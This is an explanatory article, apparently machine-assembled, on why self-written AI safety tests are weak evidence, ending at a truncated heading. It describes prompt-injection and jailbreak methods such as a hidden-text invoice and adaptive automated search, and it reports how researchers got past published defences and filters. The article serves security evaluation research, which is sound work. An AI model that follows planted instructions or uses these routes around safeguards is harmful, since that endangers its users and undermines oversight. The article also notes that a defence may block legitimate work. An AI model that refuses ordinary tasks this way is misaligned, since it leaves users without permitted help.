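# Self-written safety evaluations and open attack challenges

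## Who does what when a safety policy is tested

Companies that build AI systems write safety policies, which are rules for what those systems may and may not do. Before releasing a system, a company usually tests whether people can get round these rules. Structured attempts to get round them are called red teaming. The testers often also wrote the policy or built the mechanism that enforces it, which makes the test an author-written evaluation. An open attack challenge is a public invitation to attack a fixed version of a system under rules that the organiser publishes beforehand, usually with prizes. It brings in attackers the author did not pick and commits the organiser in advance to what counts as a success.

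### The basic terms

Suppose a small firm runs a payment assistant, a language model that reads the firm's emails and invoices and can send bank transfers. Its safety policy is that it may pay only the landlord, the electricity company and the accountant. A commercial chatbot's policy covers far more, and its developers may write it as text, train it into the model or build it into the surrounding software. A defence is the mechanism that enforces a policy against people who try to get round it. At this firm, the defence is a permission check, a few lines of code written by the engineer that compare the name on every transfer with a list of the three allowed names.

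In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to produce what its policy forbids. For example, someone might get a chatbot to answer a question about a poison it normally refuses to discuss by saying the question is research for a novel. A jailbreak is universal if the same method works across many forbidden requests. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, so that it acts against its user or operator. A stranger might email a firm an invoice with a line of white text instructing the firm's payment assistant to pay him as well.

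*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose intent the attacker works against. A jailbreak goes against the intent of the model's designer and usually aims at content that could harm the public. A prompt injection goes against the intent of the user and harms particular people, for example by leaking their data, deleting their files or sending emails they didn't authorise. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for any attack that exploits the way untrusted input is combined with a prompt from a more trusted party, so a user can carry one out too. The narrower sense corresponds to what NIST calls indirect prompt injection.

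A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can reach and can spend. For the payment assistant, it might say that the attacker can send the firm any email he likes and knows the three names, but cannot log in to the bank or alter the code. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing machine-learning systems against deliberately misleading inputs, adds the attacker's goal to the list and treats the threat model as part of the defence. It argues that without a threat model, a claim of security is often either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, an attacker who can rewrite the engineer's list of names can obviously get paid, so testing that attack teaches nobody anything.

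A static attack comes from a fixed list written without knowledge of the defence being tested. The engineer might download fifty injection texts that worked on other assistants last year and send them to hers. In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets a particular defence after the defender has fully specified it. He could read her code, see that it compares names but ignores account numbers, and send an invoice with the landlord's name and his own account number.

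This definition of an adaptive attack follows *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). Under the paper's definition, if a defender changes the defence after a test, an attack is adaptive only if it takes the new version into account. Once the engineer adds account numbers to her check, last week's invoice is no longer an adaptive attack and becomes another item on the fixed list.

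The attack success rate is the number of breaks divided by a stated number of attempts, sessions, attackers or forbidden behaviours. A break is an attack result that meets the published criteria for a failure of the policy. If ten people send the assistant 200 emails in total, and three of them get one payment each, the rate is 1.5 per cent when counted by email and 30 per cent when counted by attacker. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack method works better, rest on rates that are not comparable or on measurements of low validity.

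### Five roles, and one engineer who holds them all

Any test of a defence involves five tasks. Someone writes the policy, someone writes the attacks, and someone defines what counts as a failure. A judge, who may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether each result meets that definition. Finally, someone decides what to publish.

At the small firm, the engineer does every step herself. She writes the rule about three recipients and 40 test emails, each of which asks for a payment to a stranger, because that is what she built the check to stop. She defines a failure as a transfer to a name that is not on the list. She finds no such transfer in the log and accurately tells her director that the assistant withstood 40 attacks out of 40.

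A new attacker adds little to the official result while the old criteria still apply. Suppose a colleague from another department writes the attacks and sends an invoice with the landlord's name but his own account number. The assistant pays it. The score stays perfect because the landlord's name is on the list, which makes the payment correct under the engineer's criterion.

Suppose the bookkeeper sets the criteria instead. She does not know how the check works, but she cares where the money goes. She defines a failure as any transfer to an account that does not belong to one of the three recipients, so the same invoice now counts as a failure.

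Whoever sets the criteria also sets the threat model, which can give a defence's developers considerable control over outsiders. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated threat model may be important research but is not a break, since the developers never claimed that the defence would withstand it. This rule is fair, but it also lets an engineer exclude the invoice again by writing "attackers do not know the name of our landlord" into her threat model.

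Judging a doubtful case takes more than clerical work. One email gets the assistant to prepare a transfer to a stranger and leave it in a queue for the director's approval. The engineer can honestly say that this is not a break, because no money has left the bank. A judge from outside the firm might point out that the director approves the whole queue every Friday without reading it. The bookkeeper's criteria did not mention a queue, so whoever judges the case is in effect writing a new criterion after seeing the result. Automated scoring also needs supervision. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

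Whoever decides what to publish also determines which results the director sees. The engineer might add account numbers to her check, rerun all the attacks and report only the second run. If the bookkeeper decides, the director sees both runs and learns that the first version, which may have been in use for months, would have sent the rent to anyone who could imitate the landlord's invoice.

Having someone else write the policy changes what can be tested. The engineer thought to restrict who the assistant can pay, but not how much. If the landlord sent an invoice for ten times the rent, the assistant would pay it without violating the policy, so an attacker could not score a break this way. An accountant who rewrote the policy would probably add an upper limit, and paying the inflated invoice would then count as a break.

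In published research, attackers and defenders share this work. When Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, they wrote the attacks, judged them and published the results, but they followed each original paper's evaluation procedure and added some further benchmarks. Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence under the threat model its own authors had stated. A defence that fails under these conditions has failed on its authors' terms, which makes the result hard to dispute but leaves open whether those terms were good.

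### Kerckhoffs's principle

The invoice trick depended on the permission check ignoring account numbers. The engineer could object that no outsider would know this, but cryptographers have long had an answer to that objection. *La Cryptographie militaire* (Kerckhoffs, 1883) set out requirements for military ciphers, the second of which was that a system should not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

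Kerckhoffs meant that the material part of the system, such as the tables, codebooks and mechanical devices, should be public. He did not mean the key, which is the short piece of information that unlocks a particular set of messages. Under his third requirement, correspondents could change the key at will. But an army has to give the equipment to many people, and the enemy could capture it in any engagement one of them took part in, even without traitors. He wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked.

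*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form of the principle, which is that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys, and everything else should count as public knowledge. Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". The principle requires a system to stay secure even if an attacker knows its design, but it does not require the designer to publish that design.

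Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. A defender should assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The defender may still keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker who can query the system freely cannot extract it. Random numbers generated anew for each input can qualify, but a fixed random quantity added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

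By this standard, the engineer is relying on a poor secret when she hopes that nobody will read her code. One former employee can reveal it, and she cannot replace it without rewriting the check. A one-time code from the director's phone would be a better secret. The problem is harder for a refusal that a developer has trained into a language model, because it has nothing that corresponds to a key. An attacker who learns where the refusal is weak keeps that advantage until the developer changes the model or adds another defence.

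A claim of robustness is incomplete until it states what the attackers knew. "Nobody got a forbidden payment out of the assistant" is a much stronger claim if the attackers had read the code than if they had only an email address. Security against people who know everything implies security against people who know less, but the reverse does not hold. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. At the first, attackers can inspect its parameters and internal states. At the second, they see only its outputs and their probability scores, and at the third, they see only the outputs.

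Athalye and colleagues instead list the items that a defender might reveal or withhold:

- the model's architecture and its weights (the numbers that training has set)
- the training algorithm and the training data
- the randomness that the system uses when it runs
- permission to send it queries

They believe that in a compelling threat model, the attacker at least knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query it. A member of the public who attacks a commercial chatbot through its web page can usually only query it.

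The claim should state the attacker's budget for the same reason. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit computing power artificially, since a defence that takes ten seconds to defeat is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues also assume ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much trouble it causes attackers. They make an exception for problems as hard as those that protect modern ciphers, which present technology cannot solve, so the exception does not cover a defence that can be defeated in a few days on rented processors.

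### Conflict of interest

The engineer in the payment example can be honest and still have a conflict of interest. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a US committee's chapter about doctors and medical researchers, treats a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. The engineer's primary interest is to find out whether anyone can get money out of the assistant. Her secondary interests are to finish on time and to have built something that works. The committee counts money, recognition and professional advancement as secondary interests, and it regards most secondary interests as legitimate within limits. Conflict-of-interest rules concentrate on money largely because it is easier to measure.

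By this definition, the conflict exists whether or not it affects her. Pointing it out is a judgement about her role, and her successor would have the same conflict if she left the firm.

She might ask people to look at her record or check her results, but the National Academies committee saw problems with both. Outsiders can seldom establish anyone's motives, trying would be slow and intrusive, and an interest can influence people without their knowing it. Many of those who depend on a professional decision cannot assess it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage. Checking results is less of a problem for software than for medicine, since a stranger can sometimes rerun a test. But he needs the test and the system, and at the small firm the engineer decides whether he gets them.

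Giving a role to someone else brings in that person's interests. An outside attacker who earns a prize for every break wants doubtful cases to count, while the engineer wants them not to. Her interest in the outcome is only one reason the director learned so little from the engineer's forty emails. She had never thought of the account number, and she would not have thought of it even with nothing at stake.

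## Why a policy author's own tests are weak evidence

The engineer left the account number out of both the permission check and the forty test emails because she wrote them with the same thief in mind, a stranger who asks for money under his own name. If she had imagined a thief who uses the landlord's name, she would have included account numbers in the check from the start.

A shared blind spot like this is enough to make a pass weak evidence, and there are often other problems. An author may adjust the defence until it passes her existing tests, stop attacking it too soon, read doubtful results in its favour, or report only the runs that went well.

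### Blind spots

Glenford Myers's textbook *The Art of Software Testing* gives software engineers a rule, which lecturers at the University of Auckland (2015) quote as "A programmer should avoid attempting to test his or her own program." Myers compared self-testing to proofreading your own writing, which he thought any writer knew to be a bad idea. Purdue University's course notes on the book, also titled *The Art of Software Testing*, explain that because a programmer knows what the code should do, she may not recognise when it does something else. When the engineer reads "Landlord, rent, paid" in her log, she sees a correct payment, because that is what the line means when everything works.

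The Register's *Rules of Thumb (sometimes) considered harmful* (2005) points out that a programmer who misunderstands the specification or the business may build the same misunderstanding into her tests. Suppose the landlord sold the building in spring and nobody told the engineer. The old landlord is still on her list, and one of her tests confirms that his rent goes through. The code and the test agree because she held the same false belief when she wrote both.

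Cryptographers have a similar saying, usually credited to Bruce Schneier. His version in *The Cult of Schneier* (2009) covers any security system: "Anyone can design a security system that he himself cannot break." He first wrote it about ciphers, in a 1998 memo to amateur designers. In the longer version, quoted in the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, he says that anyone from the most clueless amateur to the best cryptographer can easily design a cipher they can't break themselves, but that it is hard to design one that nobody else can break after years of analysis.

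Schneier writes in *Schneier's Law* that the writer Cory Doctorow named the remark in 2004, but that the idea is much older. The historian David Kahn had written that many intelligent men believed they could invent an unbreakable cipher if they just tried. In 1864, Charles Babbage described a similar conviction among people who dabbled in deciphering.

The remark holds for experts because a designer who can break his own cipher repairs it or throws it away. Every cipher he shows to other people, good or bad, is therefore one that he could not break, so his failure to break it gives a stranger almost no help in judging whether it is good.

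Ordinary use is also weak evidence. Schneier compares the amateur cryptographer to someone who tries brain surgery after reading a book about it. The surgeon learns of his mistake when the patient dies, but an insecure cipher works until somebody breaks it. In *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography*, Schneier (2015) gives the example of the Open Smart Grid Protocol, a communication standard for electricity networks. Cryptanalysts recovered the secret key used in its message check with 13 queries, and a more elaborate attack needed four. The protocol derived its encryption key from the same key, so they could read messages as well as forge them. The payment assistant could likewise pay the rent correctly for years before anyone sent it a false invoice.

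### Tuning, stopping early and generous marking

Schneier's *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* describes a client who had no training in cryptography but wanted to design his own cipher. Schneier's company, Counterpane, analysed it and broke it in a day. The client fixed it and sent it back, and Counterpane broke it again in two days. His fix presumably dealt with the attack he had seen. If he had tested the fix himself, he might have rerun that attack, watched it fail and concluded that the cipher was secure.

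An engineer with a list of known attacks can make the same mistake. Suppose she runs fifty downloaded injection texts and nine of them get the assistant to attempt a payment. She adds a filter that rejects any email containing a phrase from those nine, reruns the list and gets a perfect score. An attacker who rewords one of the nine gets past the filter. Repairing what she found is one purpose of testing, but she has now used the list to build the defence, so a perfect score on it is weak evidence of how the defence will handle a text she has not seen. Machine-learning researchers keep their test data separate from their training data for the same reason.

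She also has to decide when to stop testing. *The Psychology of Testing*, a section of Myers's book, defines testing as running a program with the intent of finding errors. Myers thought that people are highly goal-oriented, so someone who sets out to show that a program has no errors will subconsciously work towards that result. In a security test, she might stop after forty emails because the afternoon is over and nothing has gone wrong.

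*The Unconscious Art of Software Testing* quotes Myers's view that the most important considerations in software testing are economics and human psychology. Both give an engineer reason to stop testing her own policy, since every break she finds means more work for her and spoils something she was pleased with. A thief has the opposite incentives because he gets nothing until he succeeds. Forty failed attempts to break a policy are therefore weaker evidence of its safety when they come from an author who hoped to fail than when they come from an attacker who hoped to be paid.

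Generous marking happens when a result is unclear. Suppose the engineer's check ignores small spelling differences, because real invoices are full of typing errors. The log shows a payment to a company whose name differs by one letter from the electricity supplier's. She takes it for a typing error and moves on, but it could equally be a company that a thief registered last week. The Purdue notes warn that a tester who has not written down the correct result beforehand is likely to accept a plausible but wrong one, which Myers called "the eye seeing what it wants to see". If she had written down the correct account number for each test, she could have checked the payment against it.

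A policy author can also choose which test results to report. Rebecca Wolf, an education researcher who studied companies' evaluations of their own teaching products, told The Hechinger Report for *The dark side of education research* that she suspects a developer is more likely to call a failed trial a "pilot" and file it away. The engineer could likewise call a failed first run a rehearsal and leave it out of her report.

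None of these problems requires bad faith. Blind spots involve none, because nobody can conceal a flaw she doesn't know about. Tuning, early stopping and generous marking all happen in honest people's ordinary work, although a dishonest person could do any of them on purpose. Selective reporting comes closest to requiring bad faith, since someone has to leave out a result she has, but she may sincerely believe that the first run didn't count.

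The distinction matters when a company chooses a remedy. It can deal with selective reporting by requiring the engineer to announce every run before she starts it. A signed declaration of honesty may discourage deliberate cheating. Neither measure would have led her to include the account number in her tests. To catch that kind of omission, the company needs someone who thinks about payments differently than she does.

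### What a pass is worth in numbers

Probability can show how weak the evidence is. Call a policy sound if it and its defence withstand every attack within the threat model, and flawed otherwise. As an invented example, suppose the director thinks before any testing that there is a 50 per cent chance the policy is sound. Suppose also that a sound policy always passes the engineer's tests, and that a flawed one fails them 30 per cent of the time.

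Suppose that of 200 policies, 100 are sound and 100 are flawed. All the sound ones pass the engineer's tests, and so do 70 of the flawed ones. Of the 170 that pass, 100 are sound, or about 59 per cent. A perfect score therefore raises the director's confidence that a policy is sound from 50 to about 59 per cent.

Now suppose outsiders test the same policies and catch 90 per cent of the flawed ones. Only 10 flawed policies pass along with the 100 sound ones, so a policy that passes has a 100 in 110 chance of being sound, or about 91 per cent. A pass from the outsiders is therefore stronger evidence than a pass from the engineer, even if both describe their results in the same words.

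The general formula is a case of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If *p* is the probability that the policy is sound before the test, and *d* is the probability that the test exposes a flawed policy, then after a pass

probability that the policy is sound = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

The number of attacks does not appear in the formula. It matters only to the extent that more attacks raise *d*, and forty versions of the same email may barely raise it.

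The director's confidence after a test also depends on their confidence before it. If most policies of this kind turn out to be flawed, the director might start out only 10 per cent confident that this one is sound. A pass from the engineer would raise that to about 14 per cent, and a pass from the outsiders would raise it to about 53 per cent, which is still close to even odds.

Running several weak tests raises confidence only slowly. If three independent tests each expose a flawed policy 30 per cent of the time, 70 of the 100 flawed policies pass the first test, 49 pass the first two and about 34 pass all three. Passing all three brings confidence that a policy is sound to about 74 per cent. A company would need seven such tests to beat one test by the outsiders.

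But independence is a strong assumption. If the engineer and two colleagues all learned about payment fraud from the same training course, they may well overlook the same things. In the extreme case, their tests expose the same 30 policies, so the second and third tests find nothing new and passing all three leaves confidence at 59 per cent.

Most teams probably fall in between. Suppose that half of the flawed policies have a flaw that none of the three testers would think of, and that each tester has a 60 per cent chance of finding any of the others. Each test still exposes 30 per cent of flawed policies overall. A policy that passes all three tests now has about a 65 per cent chance of being sound. More testers of the same kind could not raise that chance above 67 per cent, because 50 flawed policies would still pass alongside the 100 sound ones.

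The same method shows the effect of tuning. Suppose the engineer patches each of the 30 flawed policies that her tests exposed until it passes. Ten of the patches make the policy sound, and the other 20 deal only with the emails on her list. All 200 policies now pass, and 110 are sound. Her testing has produced ten more sound policies, but a director who hears only that a policy passed should be 55 per cent confident that it is sound.

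The answer would be more useful if the director also knew how many runs the policy took to pass. A policy that passed first time has a 59 per cent chance of being sound, compared with 33 per cent for one that passed only after patching. A director who isn't told about the failed run can't distinguish the two cases.

### What other fields have measured

Nobody can measure the 30 and 90 per cent in a real system, but researchers in education, medicine and criminology have many times compared results from evaluators who had a stake in the outcome with results from independent ones. Education has the closest parallel to a self-written test, because researchers who try out a teaching programme sometimes write the exam as well. They usually report an effect size. This is the difference between the average scores of pupils who had the programme and pupils who did not, divided by the standard deviation,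 a measure of how spread out the scores are.

Cheung and Slavin (2016) examined 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes from 12 reviews. Effect sizes were roughly twice as large on measures made by the experimenters as on independent ones, according to the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021). They were also roughly twice as large in small trials as in large ones, and in published articles as in unpublished documents. These features may occur together in one study, so the three figures should not be multiplied.

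One reason for the gap is that researchers may test material that only one group has studied. If one class spends a month on volcanoes and another follows the usual syllabus, an exam about volcanoes will favour the first class even if its pupils are no better at science. Slavin and Madden (2011) compared such exams with exams on material that both groups had studied, and found much larger effects on the exams that covered only one group's material in every comparison. The Best Evidence Encyclopedia, which reviews educational programmes, excludes such exams from its averages. The What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's archive of programme evaluations, included them at the time.

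Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) sorted the measures in the archive's evaluations by whether their makers had a possible stake in the programme. Their sample, according to EdCentral, contained 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes. After controlling for study quality and programme characteristics, they still found larger effects on the measures whose makers had a possible stake. They concluded that the two kinds of measure overlap only minimally in what they test. So a home-made exam may test a different skill from the independent one, as well as being more lenient. Similarly, the director wants to know whether the firm's money is safe, but the engineer's score measures whether the assistant refuses strangers who use their own names.

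Independent exams can also be unfair to a programme because they may miss what it set out to teach, as Gilbert and Soland (2026) note in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*. Across 54 outcomes from 32 randomised trials, the average effect was 0.10 standard deviations on independent measures and 0.14 standard deviations higher on measures that researchers had developed for the study. Gilbert and Soland looked for the source of this gap in pupils' answers to individual questions.

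Gilbert and Soland found that effects were larger where a programme helped much more with some questions than with others. On one vocabulary test, the average effect was about 0.5 standard deviations, but the effect for the word "settle" was more than 3, even though the programme had reportedly not taught that word directly. When they allowed for this unevenness between questions, the gap between the two kinds of measure shrank only from 0.14 to 0.12, so most of it remains unexplained. Few of their trials had both kinds of measure, so other differences between the trials may account for part of the gap. They report that Wolf and Harbatkin, who compared the two kinds of measure within the same study, found a gap of between 0.24 and 0.32 standard deviations.

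Other research looks at who ran or paid for a study, regardless of who wrote the exam. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) used the same US archive. Among studies of the same programme, those its developer had carried out or funded showed effects 1.7 times as large as independent ones. Developers of good programmes might be more willing to test them, which would make developers' studies look better on average without any bias, but this could not explain different results for the same programme.

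An earlier draft of the paper, which The Hechinger Report described in 2019, covered 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones. Eighteen programmes had studies of both kinds. Wolf told the outlet that there were some cases of fraud but that she would not call it fraud across the board. She said developers believe in their products and want a study that shows those products at their best. She also found that the studies differed in which pupils they counted. In one developer's study, the researchers excluded some pupils who had been randomly assigned to the programme group.

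In the published version, Wolf and colleagues say it is unclear why the gap exists, but they found some sign that developers are more likely to leave disappointing results unpublished. A government or foundation that pays for a study expects a report whatever the result, whereas a developer can choose not to release one. Wolf and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the best outcomes.

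Medicine has a large body of evidence on how funding relates to study results. Lundh and colleagues' 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covered 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in every 100 other studies favoured the product, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. Favourable overall conclusions were 1.34 times as common in sponsored studies, though the reviewers rated this evidence as low quality. For harms, the review had only four papers, and the confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show a difference in either direction.

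Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers assigned patients to treatments or followed them up. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, the practice of keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there was an industry bias that standard checks for bias do not explain. They also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with the studies' own results, which looks like generous interpretation. These findings suggest that an AI company's own evaluation could satisfy a checklist of good practice and still favour the company.

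### Bias or better delivery

Criminologists have found a similar pattern among people who evaluate programmes to prevent reoffending. Of the 50 earlier meta-analyses they reviewed, which are studies that pool the results of many others, 12 had tested whether the evaluator's involvement in the treatment mattered. In 11 of the 12, effects were larger when evaluators had influence over the treatment or took part in it. In the criminologists' own meta-analysis of 300 randomised trials, evaluators with great influence again reported consistently and substantially larger effects than other evaluators.

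There are two possible explanations for why a programme looks better when its developers evaluate it. On the cynical view, developers inflate their results, intentionally or not, because they have a stake in them. On the high-fidelity view, the programme really does work better while its developers are involved, because they understand it, train the staff properly and notice when someone skips a session. An independent evaluator may therefore be measuring a worse version of the programme.

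Faithful delivery of the programme is a plausible explanation for the crime-prevention trials, and it could account for some of the gap between developers' and independent studies of the same teaching programme. It is a much weaker explanation for results on exams that researchers write themselves, because better teaching alone cannot explain why the same pupils, after the same lessons, show a larger gain on the researchers' exam than on another. Wolf and Harbatkin also concluded that differences in how faithfully schools delivered the programmes did not explain their results.

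Some criminologists have objected that developers are suspected of bias while independent evaluators are not. An independent evaluator may, perhaps without realising it, see his job as proving that a programme does not work, so the gap between developers' studies and independent ones could partly reflect his bias and not the developer's. The objection also applies to anyone who builds a reputation by breaking other people's systems. These comparisons do not settle the matter because evaluators were not randomly assigned to programmes, whereas economists in India have randomly assigned the auditors who check factories for pollution.

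The high-fidelity explanation also applies to software. Suppose an outside tester installs the payment assistant, forgets to switch on the permission check and reports that it pays anyone who asks. The engineer would be right to reject the result, because a fair test has to use the defence as she configured it, or at least as her instructions tell a customer to configure it. But if customers often forget to switch the check on, the outsider has found a real problem. The engineer's own result would then be accurate for her installation but misleading for theirs.

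The sizes of these gaps do not carry over to AI, because an effect that is 1.7 times as large does not translate into a probability of exposing a flawed policy. Self-testing is probably riskier in security than in education because attackers, unlike pupils, search for weaknesses. They look for the one email that a defence fails to stop, so a small blind spot can do far more harm than its share of the test would suggest. Re-tests of published AI defences provide more direct evidence.

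### Where self-tests are useful

Authors still have good reason to test their own work. The Purdue version of Myers's rule includes the qualifier "whenever possible", and the Auckland lecturers suggest that good writers revise their work a few times before showing it to anyone. The Register argues that if programmers hand over untested work, the quality-assurance team will efficiently find the silly errors, then run out of time and perhaps miss the complicated ones. Similarly, an outside attacker who spends the first week discovering that the permission check crashes on an empty invoice has a week less to look for the landlord trick.

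The author also knows the system better than anyone else. The engineer knows that her check ignores small spelling differences because she wrote that line. An outsider who could only send emails might take weeks to discover it. Her knowledge is most useful as a list of places to attack, which she can give to people who will think of attacks she would not.

A failed self-test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. In the simple example, where a sound policy always passes, one failure proves that the policy is flawed. Real tests sometimes fail sound policies, so suppose this happens to 5 per cent of them. Of 35 policies that fail, 5 are sound and 30 are flawed. A failure therefore lowers the director's confidence from 50 per cent to about 14, while a pass raises it only to about 58. The conflict of interest also makes a reported failure more credible, because the engineer reported it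 despite having good reason to hope for a pass.

Self-tests also catch regressions, old faults that return after someone changes the program, with little effort. Developers usually automate these checks, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reading 3*, a course text on testing, lists automated regression tests among the things students should understand. Once the engineer has added account numbers to her check, she can add the false rent invoice to her forty emails and run all forty-one after every change. If a colleague later rewrites the check and drops the account numbers by mistake, the test on the forty-first email will reveal the fault within minutes, without anyone having to hire an attacker.

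## What happened when outsiders re-tested published AI defences

Researchers who publish a defence for an AI system usually report their own tests of it. Several other groups have re-tested such defences with attacks designed specifically against them, and most of the defences failed. The earliest re-tests examined defences for image-recognition programs.

### Image classifiers

An image classifier gives a picture a label, such as "cat" or "lorry". An adversarial example is a picture with changes that are too small for a person to notice but make the classifier label it wrongly. Researchers usually score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

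Athalye and colleagues tested every defence in the papers accepted for the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, except two with mathematical proofs and one whose developers claimed security only against attackers without full access to the classifier. The developers of the remaining nine claimed that their defences would withstand attackers with full access. The team defeated six of the nine completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0 and 9 per cent on the six and to 55 per cent on the seventh.

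All seven had the same weakness. An attacker normally makes an adversarial example by computing the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, then taking a small step in that direction and repeating. These defences made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness, so the usual attack failed. But the adversarial examples still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them by approximating the gradient in other ways.

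The outside testers also listed signs that an attack failed because it was flawed, not because the defence worked. One sign is that the attack fails even when it may change a picture without limit, since an attacker with that freedom can always fool the classifier. The developers could have run this check themselves.

By 2020, nearly all developers of new defences tested them with adaptive attacks, which almost none had done in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether this had made the defences trustworthy. They chose thirteen defences that had passed peer review at one of three leading conferences and that each clearly illustrated a different idea. They state that they reported every defence they initially chose, whatever the result. This matters because a team could also get a perfect record by attacking thirty defences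 and reporting only the thirteen it broke.

Tramèr and colleagues got round all thirteen defences, most of which added no robustness. The developers of one had deliberately hidden its gradients, two years after Athalye and colleagues showed how to get past that. Others had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without considering how to change it for their own. The new attacks used only well-known techniques and were simpler than those the developers had tried, so Tramèr and colleagues called the problem methodological rather than technical. They contacted all the developers before submitting the paper. One group never replied, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

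### Eight defences on two small models

Nasr and colleagues think testing got worse when researchers turned to language models. Many went back to fixed lists of known attacks or ran a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defence.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. They chose what they considered a representative and practical set from earlier work and implemented each defence themselves. They drew 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark Zhan had helped create. The planted instruction told the agent to do direct harm, such as making a payment, in half the cases and to steal data in the other half. The attackers had full access to the model and the defence, and used an automated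 search to find extra text that would make the agent obey the planted instruction.

Without any defence, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded in 56 per cent of cases on one small model, Vicuna-7B, and in 9 per cent on another, Llama3-8B. Most of the defences lowered these rates, in one case from 56 to 12 per cent. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate above 50 per cent for every defence tested, on both models. One filter flagged 61 per cent of the original injections, but only 1 per cent of the adapted ones on Vicuna-7B and 10 per cent on Llama3-8B.

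Zhan and colleagues built their own versions of the defences, so their results are better evidence about the underlying ideas than about any developer's published score. They also did not measure how the defences affected ordinary use, so a defence could have achieved a low attack success rate by blocking legitimate work.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published a broader re-test, which later appeared at the security conference USENIX Security 2026. They chose twelve recent defences to cover a wide range of techniques:

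- three that add instructions or markers to the model's prompt
- three that train the model on examples of attacks
- four filters, which are separate models that check text for attacks
- two that rely on a secret the attacker is assumed not to know

Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve published AI defences and achieved attack success rates above 90 per cent against most of them. Most of the developers had originally reported rates near zero.

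Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed attack texts, scored the system's responses and revised the most promising texts. In one version, one language model wrote the texts and another scored them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. Another version used reinforcement learning, which trained the attacking model by rewarding it for texts that worked.

Defences trained on known attacks did badly. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2 per cent attack success rate on the static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks for agents. The automated search raised that rate to 96 per cent. Circuit Breakers, which is meant to block jailbreaks, failed in every case.

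Nasr and colleagues ran seven other defences on AgentDojo with several models. The table shows some of the results as percentages. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed with the defence on.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks, Gemini-2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
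| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| MELON (secret) | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks on the two prompt-based defences succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The 1 per cent figure comes only from testing Spotlighting on a model whose developers had already trained it to resist injections. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded 28 per cent of the time against one defence and 21 per cent against the other, so even a fixed list of attacks would have exposed both defences there.

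The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A developer who ran only that test on that model would have reported a perfect score even if the defence did nothing. GPT-5 Mini also held up better under adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues believe attackers with a larger budget would defeat it too, but they did not test this.

PIGuard did best of the seven on Gemini-2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only 39 per cent of ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74 per cent without a defence. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even their small advantage if tuned to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

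MELON was easier to break when the attacker knew its design. The defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. On the model Llama-3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76 per cent of cases without any information about MELON and in 95 per cent with a full description of it.

### A competition with more than 500 attackers

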